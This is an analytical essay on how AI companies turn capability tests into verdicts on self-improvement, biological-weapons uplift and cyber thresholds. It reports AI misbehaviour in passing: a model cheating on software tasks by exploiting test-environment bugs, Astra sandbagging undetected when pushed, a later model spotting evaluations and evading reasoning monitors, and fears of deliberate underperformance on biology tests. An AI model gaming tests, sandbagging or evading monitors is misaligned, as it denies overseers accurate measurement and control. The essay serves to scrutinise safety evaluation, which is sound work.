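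Only the debugging result comes with a written statement about the High threshold, so much of the verdict depends on it. The score is equivalent to fixing 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI's text doesn't give the indicative threshold. Astra would have needed to fix one more bug to reach a threshold of 80%, or seven more to reach 95%. The test is also small. If the 41 bugs are a fair sample of those OpenAI's researchers encounter, the 95% confidence interval for Astra's success rate is about 63% to 88%, which includes many plausible thresholds.

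OpenAI chose debugging because bugs waste computing power and delay experiments, and because it expects debugging to be "an early bellwether" of research ability. If so, a model that can't debug well enough probably lacks the broader capability too. But this inference also requires a sensible cut-off, and OpenAI's explanation suggests a very demanding one. It wrote that research debugging is not fully solved because models "still solve only a subset" of bugs that experienced researchers may need hours or days to fix. It had used the same sentence about GPT-5.6.

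A model could meet the threshold without fixing every bug. An engineer who could fix 32 of 41 bugs that had each held up an experienced researcher for hours or days would be a very good assistant. OpenAI could give the same bugs to mid-career engineers who had never seen them and use their scores as the cut-off. It already sets and publishes cut-offs based on experts' scores for several of its biology tests.

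None of the five tests measures impact on researchers. The threshold's baseline is 2024, but OpenAI's written comparisons are mostly with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and so cover only the latest part of the total gain. OpenAI could test more directly whether Astra meets the threshold by comparing how long its researchers take to complete similar projects with Astra and with 2024 tools.

OpenAI also has extensive records of how its staff use its models. To check for misaligned behaviour, it ran Astra through a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding tool. A similar exercise could estimate how many of those tasks Astra completes correctly without help, and how many it cannot do that a mid-career engineer would find easy. Anthropic's best evidence about Claude Opus 4.6 was of this kind.

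There was also little outside evidence. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, but the model cheated so often, for example by exploiting bugs in the test environment, that METR didn't consider the resulting time estimate robust. METR then looked at other test results and incident reports from OpenAI, and judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. That judgment supports the claim that Sol was below Critical. It doesn't show whether Sol was below High, because a model can be an excellent assistant and still fall far short of full automation. The self-improvement part of Astra's card has no outside evaluation.

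Another reason for caution about Astra's scores is sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. OpenAI found that when testers pushed Astra to sandbag, it could do so without the company's monitors detecting it. OpenAI did not report that Astra sandbagged on the self-improvement tests, but a low score is now weaker evidence that the model lacks an ability, because the monitors might have missed it.

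### The research intern

On September 6, 2026, three days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set the company's research priorities. OpenAI's target for a full automated researcher is March 2028.

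At the time, OpenAI rated Astra as not High in self-improvement. It revised the Astra card several times that month, including on September 9, but its change log lists no revision of that rating.

The two statements can reasonably be read as consistent. An intern is junior to a mid-career engineer, and OpenAI's definition covers only well-defined tasks, whereas an experienced engineer can take a vague request and work out what needs doing. People also had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026). If researchers spend much of their day helping the system, its impact may be well below that of a highly capable engineer.

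The word "intern" may also understate the claim. OpenAI's definition measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled researcher, and few human interns could reliably do several days of a skilled researcher's work from one set of instructions. The need for human direction counts against a Critical rating but not a High one, because assistants work under direction. Researchers can also run many copies of the system at once, which they cannot do with a human assistant, and the comparison is with 2024, when they had nothing similar.

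The claim and the rating are compatible, because the claim is about tasks the system can do and the rating is about its effect on every researcher. A system could do impressive work for a few teams while most researchers gained little from it. But the claim makes the below-threshold rating hard to accept without a measurement of the effect on all researchers, and the written account of Astra's tests doesn't include one.

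The intern might also have been running on a stronger model than Astra. That would explain the difference in timing, but OpenAI would still have needed to rate the stronger system, because its framework also covers important agents used only internally if they represent a substantial increase in capability. However, OpenAI promises to publish results only for major deployments.

### GPT-6.2 Astra crosses the line

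OpenAI's verdict changed in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter review of the models' system card, quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement while the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol does not. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the threshold, rather than classifying it as High only as a precaution. It called Astra the first model meeting the threshold that it was deploying externally, which leaves open whether an internal model had met it earlier.

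Mowshowitz had expected the result and credited OpenAI for admitting it "rather than dodging". OpenAI also increased its monitoring and checks on the model's alignment, but he doubts these steps would be enough when they mattered most.

The different ratings for Astra and Sol show how much the word "impact" leaves to judgement. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Sol came within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark from the software company Cognition, at about one-fifth of the cost, and that many employees use Sol as their default model for technical and non-technical work. A cheaper model that researchers use all day might help them more than a stronger one they save for difficult problems. The threshold refers to help for every researcher, so use and cost ought to matter. One coding benchmark can't show that OpenAI rated Sol wrongly, since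 Astra may be much better at the longer and less clearly defined parts of research. But if the rating depends on that difference, the evidence should come from those parts.

Now that Astra is rated High, it may be difficult to establish by testing whether the next model is still below Critical. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The speed test for Critical is less affected because it depends on how quickly OpenAI produces better models. OpenAI could start publishing how long each generation took, alongside the 2024 figure, well before the ratio gets near five.

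### Google's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework has two for AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use in AI development has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a roughly comparable total cost. These levels resemble Anthropic's two current tests, but Google's automation level concerns the work of a single team rather than that of all the company's research scientists and engineers, as Anthropic's does.

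Google also sets alert thresholds on its tests, below the level at which a model would have the dangerous capability. Each threshold has to be low enough that a model will trigger it before a later model could reach the critical level between rounds of testing. For example, if scores on a test rise by 0.1 a month and Google tests every three months, the alert threshold has to be at least 0.3 below the score at which the danger begins. If progress speeds up, Google can lower the threshold or test more often.

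A model that reaches an alert threshold has not necessarily reached the critical level. Google then assesses how close the model is to that level and what risk it poses, consulting outside experts if necessary, and draws up a response plan. This is a sensible way to build in a margin, but it works only if Google knows roughly what score corresponds to the critical level. The 2025 framework contains no figures for the alert thresholds, so readers can't use it to judge the size of the margin.

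The score can also depend on how the developer counts attempts. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, recalculating one AI research test to allow for several attempts raised the score from about 0.15 to about 0.72. The model would cross any alert threshold between those two scores under the second calculation but not the first.

Differences of this size are easy to produce. A model that succeeds 15% of the time has a 73% chance of at least one success in eight independent attempts (1 − 0.85^8 ≈ 0.73). Which figure is more relevant depends on the work. A researcher who wants faster code can run eight attempts, time each one and keep the best, so the higher figure is a better guide to how useful the model is. If she wants to know which of eight research ideas is worth a month of computing, she can't easily tell which attempt succeeded, so the lower figure is more relevant. A company looking for an early warning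 should use the higher figure, since a false alarm at this stage leads only to a closer look.

### The verdict on Gemini 4 Argon

In its autumn 2026 safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, Google lists the thresholds that it cannot rule out the model approaching if it had no safeguards. The list includes the first levels for help with cyberattacks and with biological weapons, and a warning level for stealth and situational awareness, abilities that could let a model undermine or evade human oversight. Neither AI research threshold is on the list, which implies that Google considers Argon below both.

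Google added an overall assessment of how far AI has automated machine-learning research within Google DeepMind. This suits the acceleration threshold much better than a benchmark does, because that threshold depends on what has happened when people used the models. Similar evidence would help to settle OpenAI's High rating. But Google states no cut-off for the assessment, so readers cannot tell how much automation would have changed the verdict.

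The stealth result also affects how far Google can trust its AI research tests. If Google can't rule out that Argon is approaching the ability to evade oversight, it should be less confident that low scores on those tests reflect the model's real limits. Evidence from daily work is somewhat less vulnerable to this problem, because a model hiding its research ability would have to underperform for months on tasks that Google's engineers relied on it to finish.

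## How do biology test results become a verdict on "significant help" with weapons?

AI companies can't observe people trying to make biological weapons with their models, so they judge the risk from exam-style tests of the model, plans that volunteers write with its help, and expert opinion. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each announced that at least one new model fell short of giving beginners significant help with a weapon. By autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic treated their strongest models as past that point, and Google could not rule out that its own was approaching it. The harder question now is how much models help people who already have training, and there is less evidence about that.

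### Beginners and specialists

Anthropic and OpenAI each have one threshold for beginners seeking a known weapon and another for trained people seeking something new. Their thresholds for beginners are similar. Anthropic's covers significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, and OpenAI's High level covers meaningful help to novices, whom it defines in nearly the same way. Google DeepMind's early 2025 framework set its first level at significant help to an actor with few resources, enough to substantially increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties.

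The thresholds for trained people differ more. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could run the whole process through laboratory equipment without human involvement. In March 2025 Anthropic introduced its equivalent, CBRN-4 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), which a model crossed if it could "substantially uplift" moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Anthropic later explained this as making a second-tier programme as sophisticated and successful as a first-tier one.

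Anthropic reworded this threshold in 2026. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas' public record of changes in companies' terms, an intermediate version covered help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Since May 26, a model has crossed the threshold, now called CB-2, only if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to developing new weapons. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The model would have to let that team complete the work, from designing a weapon to using it, without recruiting the specialist it would otherwise need, one of perhaps a few hundred world leaders in the field.

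The change affects which models qualify, although Anthropic calls it a clarification. In 2025, Anthropic counted a substantial acceleration of existing work as uplift. A model that halved the time a capable team needed could have crossed the old threshold, but it stays below the new one if the team still has to hire the specialist. The new threshold is easier to cross in one respect, because the team doesn't need state backing.

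### Three verdicts about beginners

In 2025, OpenAI wrote that several of its biology tests put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It published results from four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. Its o3 model did so well on one that OpenAI considered the test close to saturation. On the other three, its models matched or substantially beat human experts.

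Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, criticised this verdict in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He said OpenAI had not explained how it got from the scores to the verdict, or what result would have changed its conclusion. He thought the scores suggested that o3 did have the dangerous capability, and certainly didn't rule it out. OpenAI also claimed to know how far its models were from the threshold without saying what scores on these tests would reach it.

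OpenAI may have assumed that good written answers don't enable a beginner to do the work in a laboratory. That assumption is reasonable, but if OpenAI relied on it, no score on these four tests could have put o3 over the threshold, so the verdict didn't depend on the tests.

OpenAI soon stopped needing the argument. When it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, it applied the High safeguards for biology as a precaution. According to *Risky Business*, an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, OpenAI believes an attacker would probably have to keep asking for help over weeks or months, which would give the company time to notice. In its July 2026 *GPT-5.6 System Card*, OpenAI extended the High classification to all three models in that family, including the cheapest, so it did not have to defend a claim that these models fell below the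 threshold for helping novices.

Google DeepMind justified its verdict on Gemini 2.5 Pro by saying that the model did not yet "consistently or completely" enable progress through the key bottleneck stages of making a weapon. It published results from six multiple-choice tests and mentioned open-ended testing by experts, but did not share the findings from the expert testing. It didn't compare the model with people. Stein-Perlman could not tell whether Google believed the model was weaker than a human expert, would be safe even if it were stronger, or both.

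"Consistently or completely" is also a much higher bar than "significantly". Suppose that making a weapon involves four difficult stages, and that a beginner has a 20% chance of getting through each. The chance of getting through all four is 0.2^4, or 0.16%. If a model raises the chance to 50% at three of the stages and doesn't help at the fourth, its help is neither consistent nor complete, but the beginner's overall chance rises to 2.5%, about 16 times what it was.

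Google could reply that, under its framework, one step that the model can't help with is enough to prevent the harm. That holds only if almost no beginner can get through the step alone, and in the example one in five can. To support its verdict, Google therefore needed an estimate of how hard the remaining bottlenecks are without the model, but it published none.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and the stronger Claude Opus 4 together in May 2025. It said that Sonnet 4 remained below the thresholds of concern for beginners. For Opus 4, it concluded that it could no longer clearly rule out the risk, and it applied its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic later explained that, as test results improved, it was no longer confident that the model could not help people with basic scientific training. Anthropic's card for the two models covers about ten kinds of biology test, including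 an uplift trial on acquiring weapons, sessions with experts, and questions on virology and laboratory work.

Anthropic gave cut-offs for many of these tests, but according to AI Lab Watch it mostly didn't explain what they meant or which ones the verdict depended on. Stein-Perlman called the cut-offs for the uplift trial and the questions about biological weapons absurd. He also noticed that Anthropic had declared LAB-Bench saturated for an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but didn't repeat this warning for the Claude 4 models and said only that they were below the cut-off.

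Anthropic repeatedly observed that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. If Opus 4 had been safely below the threshold, this would have shown that Sonnet 4 was too. But Anthropic didn't know whether Opus 4 was below the threshold, so a somewhat weaker model could still have been above it, and Sonnet 4 needed its own evidence.

### Novices in a real laboratory

The novice threshold concerns what people can do, and the best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. In the trial, 153 novices did real laboratory work, some with help from AI models of mid-2025 and the rest with only the internet. Four of the 77 people with the models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 others (6.6%).

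On that measure, the models gave no visible help. Hong and colleagues also combined the results of the individual tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that novices with AI help were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as those without it. The interval around this estimate ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI help could have moderately reduced novices' likelihood of success or more than doubled it.

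This result contrasts sharply with the written tests, on which o3 had matched or beaten experts. It fits the common objection that beginners may not know what to ask or how to carry out the advice, and it supports the 2025 verdicts more strongly than anything the companies published with them. But it came out months after the models went on sale, so the companies couldn't have relied on it when they made their decisions.

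The models could have nearly doubled the completion rate without the trial detecting it. In the control group, 6.6% finished, and a rough 95% interval for the difference with the models runs from 9 percentage points lower to 6 points higher. Reliably detecting a doubling would take about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part.

Small gains on single tasks might also compound. If a project required five tasks and a model made success at each one 1.4 times as likely, the chance of completing all five would be about 5.4 times as high (1.4^5). Using the ends of the interval around the 1.4 estimate, the result ranges from about a fifth of the original chance to more than 120 times it. The calculation assumes that success at one task is independent of success at the others, which is doubtful when the same person does them all. Still, it shows how the same estimate could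 look modest to one reader and alarming to another.

The trial can't provide an upper bound for the models of 2026, because those models know more and their users have had another year of practice. In Anthropic's trials with trained biologists, plans written with Claude Opus 4.5 had 5.8 critical errors on average, against 8.36 with Opus 4 six months earlier, although the later group also had more time. Newer models may help novices much more if bad advice was what held them back, but better written advice may change little if they lacked hands-on skill. Only another laboratory trial could distinguish these explanations, and nobody appears to have published one with 2026 models. The result from Hong and colleagues' control group would be a useful comparison for such a trial.

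In the 2025 article *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, asked how Anthropic had reached its precautionary classification of Opus 4. They also asked whether the tests measured a model's potential to help an amateur develop a biological weapon. The same question applies to the clearance of Sonnet 4, which depended on the same kinds of test.

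Anthropic acknowledged in November 2025 that it wasn't sure how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model. It was also unsure how much hands-on skill matters compared with theoretical knowledge. Most experts it surveyed considered hands-on skill important, but some thought it was less of a barrier than people claimed. If a developer published its probabilistic model, critics could see how much the verdict depended on its assumption about hands-on skill. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more formal link between test results and thresholds.

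### Opus 4.5 and a cut-off of two

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 with the ASL-3 safeguards, so its verdict on beginners no longer mattered much. It still had to show that the model was below CBRN-4, the threshold about state programmes. The company reported these results:

| Test | Aimed at | Comparison or cut-off | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks, two sets | Beginners' threshold | Below 50% rules the capability out; above 80% counts as a sign of it | 84.5% and 91.2% |
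| Virology questions with images | Beginners' threshold | Experts averaged 22.1% | 47.7% |
| LAB-Bench, four sets of questions | Beginners' threshold | Human level on all four | Above human level on three |
| Creative biology questions | State threshold | Biology PhDs scored 14% on some of the questions | 52.4% |
| Bioinformatics | State threshold | Experts scored 62.3% on some of the questions | 73.2% on the same questions |
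| Short computational tasks | State threshold | A lower cut-off for each of six tasks | Passed three |
| Written plans, experts with and without the model | State threshold | Twice the control group's score, or fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of 18 | 1.97 times, and 5.8 errors |

Anthropic set aside some of the high scores. It did not know what would count as a pass in creative biology, and it worried that gradual gains on such questions could hide the point at which a model crossed an important line. In bioinformatics, it had assumed that a model unable to speed up experts at basic tasks would be unlikely to cross the threshold. Opus 4.5 then beat the experts, and Anthropic argued that the lead was too small to count as a significant acceleration. That is plausible, but Anthropic made this argument only after seeing the result.

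The verdict therefore depended heavily on the trial in the table's last row. Anthropic asked people with PhD-level expertise to write a step-by-step laboratory plan for a difficult virology task. One group could use the model and the other had only the internet. The consulting firm Deloitte designed the trial and its marking scheme. Anthropic announced in advance that a doubling of the average score, or an average below 4.5 critical errors, would be an important signal of increasing capability. The average score was 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5 as with only the internet, compared with 1.82 times for Opus 4 and 1.32 times for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

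The model's group scored 0.668 on average. Dividing by 1.97 gives about 0.339 for the control group, so the model's group missed the cut-off of about 0.678 by one point on a hundred-point scale. Anthropic's written account doesn't give the number of participants or a margin of error. With human volunteers and subjective marking, a gap this small can't show whether the model was above or below the cut-off.

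A ratio is also an awkward measure because any improvement in the control group's work makes the cut-off harder to reach. If the control group scored above 0.5, no model could produce a twofold uplift, because the maximum score is 1. Anthropic gave both groups two days in the trial of Opus 4 and four days in this one, and the control group's average rose from about 0.27 to about 0.34. Measured against the earlier control group, Opus 4.5 would have had an uplift of about 2.4. That comparison is unfair because the model's group also had the extra time, but it shows that the length of a trial can decide whether a model crosses the cut-off.

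Anthropic's better argument was that a single critical error would probably make a plan unworkable, and the plans still averaged nearly six. It therefore considered both of its cut-offs highly conservative, and added that writing a plan may have little to do with carrying one out. These are good reasons to doubt that a model just above the cut-off would be dangerous. They are less reassuring about a state programme, whose staff can check each other's plans, test them in a laboratory and correct mistakes over several years. The average also doesn't show how good the best plans were, and a programme would use the best one it had.

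Ryan Greenblatt, who also criticised Anthropic's staff survey, made the same complaint about biology. He thought the verdict rested mostly on this trial, that the model was extremely close to the cut-off, and that outsiders couldn't tell how much confidence the trial deserved. He still agreed that Opus 4.5 was very likely below CBRN-4, for much the same reasons as with the AI research threshold. He wanted more outside review of the tests and an outside judgement of the situation, because he thought the models might be entering a dangerous range while the tests remained very hard to interpret.

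Anthropic had already conceded much of this. It wrote that ruling out CBRN-4 was "less clear" than it would like, mainly because it didn't understand the threat well enough. Restrictions on information limited what it knew about the state programmes, the capabilities that matter to them, and how those capabilities translate into risk. A trial can't measure progress towards a threshold that the company can't describe in detail. Yet elsewhere in the same card, Anthropic judged current models to be "significantly far away" from CBRN-4. Its policy at the time required a model to be sufficiently far from a threshold, so Anthropic needed this claim to hold, but a result of 1.97 against a cut-off of 2 doesn't support it.

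An outside biosecurity expert spent two days with the model and found that, unlike its predecessors, it produced some credible ideas for enhanced threats. Anthropic called this a preliminary warning sign. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the model during a one-week window, but Anthropic's account describes only what the centre examined, not what it found.

The verdict also covered more than Anthropic had tested. CBRN-4 included chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the company ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear tests. Anthropic doesn't publish those results, and the agency gives it only high-level figures.

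### Replacing a specialist

Anthropic could no longer say that its newer models gave trained people little help. In June 2026, *Claude Fable 5*, the company's card for that model and the more capable Mythos 5, put Mythos 5 below the threshold for new weapons. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

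That admission is close to what the 2025 threshold described, which was substantial uplift to state programmes with moderate resources. Anthropic had introduced the wording about replacing specialists two weeks earlier. The new wording may have decided the verdict, because it allows a model to significantly help a well-resourced team and still be below the threshold, as long as the team needs its specialist.

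There is a case for the new wording. If a well-funded team can't make a new pathogen mainly because it lacks rare expertise, then a model that only speeds up the team's other work doesn't remove the main obstacle. Anthropic says it revised the threshold to match the threat it is worried about. Its explanation would be more convincing if it had also reported whether Mythos 5 crossed the previous version.

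Anthropic has since kept the same pair of verdicts, treating Claude Opus 5, released in July, as having reached the threshold for known weapons but not the one for new weapons, and doing the same for Opus 5.5 in September. It also judged Mythos 5.1 to be below the threshold for new weapons, mostly on qualitative evidence. In sessions with experts and non-experts, the model failed to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas, or technical guidance with the right degree of confidence.

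Such failures fit the new threshold well. People hire a world-leading specialist for judgement and ideas, so a model that lacks them can't take the specialist's place. This inference is much more direct than predicting a novice's success in a laboratory from a multiple-choice score. It does require the evaluators to recognise first-rate judgement and to have got the best out of the model.

*Review of the CB risk determination* (2026), an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 verdict, agrees that the model is probably below the threshold but notes that the evidence may have come from fewer than ten experts, of whom only three assessed help with chemical weapons. Even if all three found that the model couldn't replace a specialist, the formula for a run of zeros would still allow up to 63% of such experts to disagree, so their opinions, though useful, can't establish what the field as a whole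 would think.

The reviewers also suspected that one automated test, a sequence-design task, had not drawn out the model's full ability. Anthropic gave the human participants two to three hours and the model a budget of one million tokens (units of text), which would cost about $50 at the price of Fable 5.1. The reviewers estimated that the people had received two to ten times as many resources as the model. They asked Anthropic to increase the budget or show how the score changes as the budget grows. If the score levelled off, that would be good evidence that the model had reached its limit. If it was still rising at $50, the test had understated the model's ability.

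They were most concerned that no outside group had checked the biology and chemistry claims before release, although Anthropic had given outside testers a near-final version for other risks, such as the model acting on its own. Such checks are possible, as SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, had assessed an Anthropic risk report with access to non-public information. It had also tested an OpenAI model before release, with the filters for dangerous biology questions switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes record scores on some of the group's benchmarks.

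Anthropic's verdicts don't always use the thresholds' terms. In June, Anthropic said, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5 gives "limited" uplift to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons. A reader can't tell from that word alone whether the help is less than significant, or significant but less than a specialist would provide.

### OpenAI and Google in autumn 2026

OpenAI determined in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Sol met its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons. In July, it had written only that it was "treating" the GPT-5.6 models as High. The stronger language might reflect better evidence or just different drafting. OpenAI's only remaining below-threshold claim is that neither model is Critical.

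Mowshowitz reports that scores fell slightly on the tests aimed at the High threshold and rose slightly overall on those aimed at the Critical threshold. He doubts the models deserve a Critical rating but isn't confident. He also worries that Astra may recognise tests and deliberately underperform. Flat scores from a model that has improved elsewhere could mean it gained nothing in biology, or the tests no longer measure what it can do. OpenAI would need other evidence to tell which is true, such as a new trial in which experts try to complete a long task with the model's help.

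Google's wording for Gemini 4 Argon is the most cautious of the three. It could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was "approaching" the first level for biological information risks, which it describes as a potential for informational uplift that could lead to severe harm. Google neither says that the model has reached that level nor claims to know that it is close. Mowshowitz found that the 217-page safety report often gave scores without any way to tell what they meant. Stein-Perlman made the same complaint about the six multiple-choice tests in 2025, when Google published far less.

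The word "information" is an important limit on what Google assesses. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) had already described this area as information risks. A written test is a reasonable measure of whether a model provides dangerous information, but it can't measure whether that information makes severe harm more likely. The randomised trial found that the two could differ greatly for novices in 2025. The revised framework also has Tracked Capability Levels, which Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes as triggers for assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

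### "We cannot make that same assurance"

In a September 2026 statement quoted in an Associated Press story carried by WHDH, Anthropic said that its models from 2025, such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, were "well below" the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. For today's models, it said, "the evidence is no longer certain, and we cannot make that same assurance".

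The claim that the older models were "well below" the threshold is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own results. In its trial, people with PhD-level expertise who used Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, against a cut-off of 2. The plans made with Opus 4 still had more than eight critical errors on average, so the help may not have been meaningful in practice. But Anthropic would have to make that argument, because 1.82 isn't obviously "well below" 2.

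Because of the change in what it could assure people of, Anthropic gave its recent models, including Fable 5, stronger safeguards that restrict a wide range of biology questions with both peaceful and harmful uses. Its policy requires much the same for a model that crosses the threshold for new weapons, with protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider set of uses. The company therefore already applies something close to the required safeguards to models it judges to be below the threshold. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would also have to identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and send policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them early.

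## How are cyber capabilities judged, and what happens when no threshold is written down?

Testers can measure a model's hacking ability more directly than its help with a biological weapon, because they can give it real software or a simulated company network and see whether it breaks in. A conclusion about hacking ability should therefore need fewer assumptions, but it still needs a threshold to compare the results with. OpenAI has two thresholds for cyberattacks and Google DeepMind has one, while version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has none.

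### How developers word their cyber thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyber thresholds that AI companies had published by the end of 2025. The table shortens the three developers' wording. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, and an exploit is a working attack that uses a flaw.

| Developer | Level | What the model must be able to do |
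|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI | Critical | Find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal |
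| Google DeepMind (2025) | Cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic (2025) | No level attached | "Significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Anthropic (version 3.4, 2026) | None | None |

OpenAI's High level concerns reasonably hardened targets and its Critical level concerns hardened ones, so part of the difference between them depends on the word "reasonably". The baselines are also unclear. OpenAI's biology threshold compares a novice's chances with those of someone using the tools of 2021, but its cyber threshold refers to "existing bottlenecks" without giving a date. Jackson and colleagues warn that developers who compare each new model with earlier AI systems, instead of with people working without AI, can come to accept every increase in danger as normal. They also object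 that thresholds often don't define the scope of the assessment, which matters because a model may be able to automate an attack when an expert directs it but not when a novice does.

The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework suggested that a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on important cyber tasks. OpenAI later removed this figure, and Jackson and colleagues don't know why. Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, set its threshold partly at a tenfold cut in what it costs an expert attacker to find new zero-days. Meta's threshold refers to flaws that would take expert teams an average of a month or more to find. Testers could check Magic's and Meta's figures by timing and costing the same work with and without the model.

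### The verdicts of 2025

In 2025, OpenAI gave two reasons for concluding that its models lacked dangerous cyber capabilities, both quoted in Zach Stein-Perlman's article for AI Lab Watch. The models could not "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, where a player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to retrieve hidden text. They also could not get through realistic simulated networks unless testers gave them the solution code.

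However, Deep Research, OpenAI's research agent, had solved 70% of the professional-level challenges without internet access. OpenAI didn't specify what score would be sufficient, so readers couldn't tell whether 70% was far below the cut-off or just short of it. The failures on simulated networks were better evidence, because a model that can't get through a practice network probably can't automate a whole attack. But under the wording OpenAI adopted that April, a model can also reach High by automating the discovery of flaws, which it might do well without being able to navigate a network.

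For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic named two kinds of network challenge as its "key indicators" of catastrophic risk but reported full results for only one kind. Opus 4 solved the single easy challenge and one of three medium ones, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had solved none of the four. For the other kind, Anthropic said only that Opus 4 generally did better than Sonnet 3.7 on all three simulated networks. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of them, so Opus 4 may have passed all three. Anthropic concluded that it had ruled out dangerous capabilities, but Stein-Perlman found the reasoning very unclear.

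Anthropic did state a linking assumption for another test, in which the model had to exploit flawed programs. It argued that models without this skill were unlikely to conduct attacks on their own or to help experts meaningfully. Outsiders can challenge that claim. They could reply, for example, that many attackers get in by deceiving employees, and that a model can help with that without being able to exploit a program.

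Google DeepMind reported scores low enough to suggest that its models lacked dangerous cyber capabilities, but it did not state its cut-offs or what results would have changed that conclusion.

Meta made the clearest mistake. It concluded from its own tests that a model lacked dangerous cyber capabilities, but when other researchers repeated some of the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Project Naptime reported the same figures for GPT-4 Turbo. Stein-Perlman accepts that the model wasn't dangerous, so Meta's conclusion was right, but its tests didn't support that conclusion because the same method would also have led Meta to clear a dangerous model.

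In November 2025, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.5 posed no catastrophic cyber risk, although the model had mostly saturated the cyber tests. Ryan Greenblatt objected that Anthropic had neither specified a threshold nor argued for its judgement. Better reporting of scores would not have met this objection. Greenblatt still thought the model was very likely safe in this respect, but he suggested that Anthropic either specify a threshold or say openly that it was only guessing and would not justify the guess.

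### Anthropic's claims without a threshold

Anthropic described a dangerous cyber capability in its 2025 policy, but Jackson and colleagues mark its risk level as "N/A". They also mention a separate compliance document in which Anthropic sorts cyber risks into tiers by how novel, persistent and automated an attack is, but did not explicitly link these tiers to thresholds.

In its September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported "no indication" that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities. This is a claim about Anthropic's evidence, so its value depends on how likely the tests were to reveal the capability. A developer could truthfully write the same sentence after one easy test or after months of testing with the best tools. The claim is also compatible with the words OpenAI used about Astra in August, because a developer can have no indication that a model has a capability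 and still be unable to rule it out.

The word "novel" narrows the claim further, because the 2025 description covered automating sophisticated attacks whether or not they were new. Jackson and colleagues describe two real cases. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in a month. In November, Anthropic reported that AI had carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign. Jackson and colleagues emphasise the speed, scale and autonomy of these operations, and criticise thresholds that concentrate on novel threats for missing gradual changes of this kind.

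Neither case was a catastrophe. Even if all 17 organisations had paid the highest ransom demanded, $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, while OpenAI reserves its thresholds for damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A developer could therefore reasonably set a threshold for catastrophic risk above such attacks. But Anthropic would need a cyber threshold to make that argument, and readers cannot tell from its statement about Opus 5.5 whether widespread automation of known attacks would have changed the conclusion.

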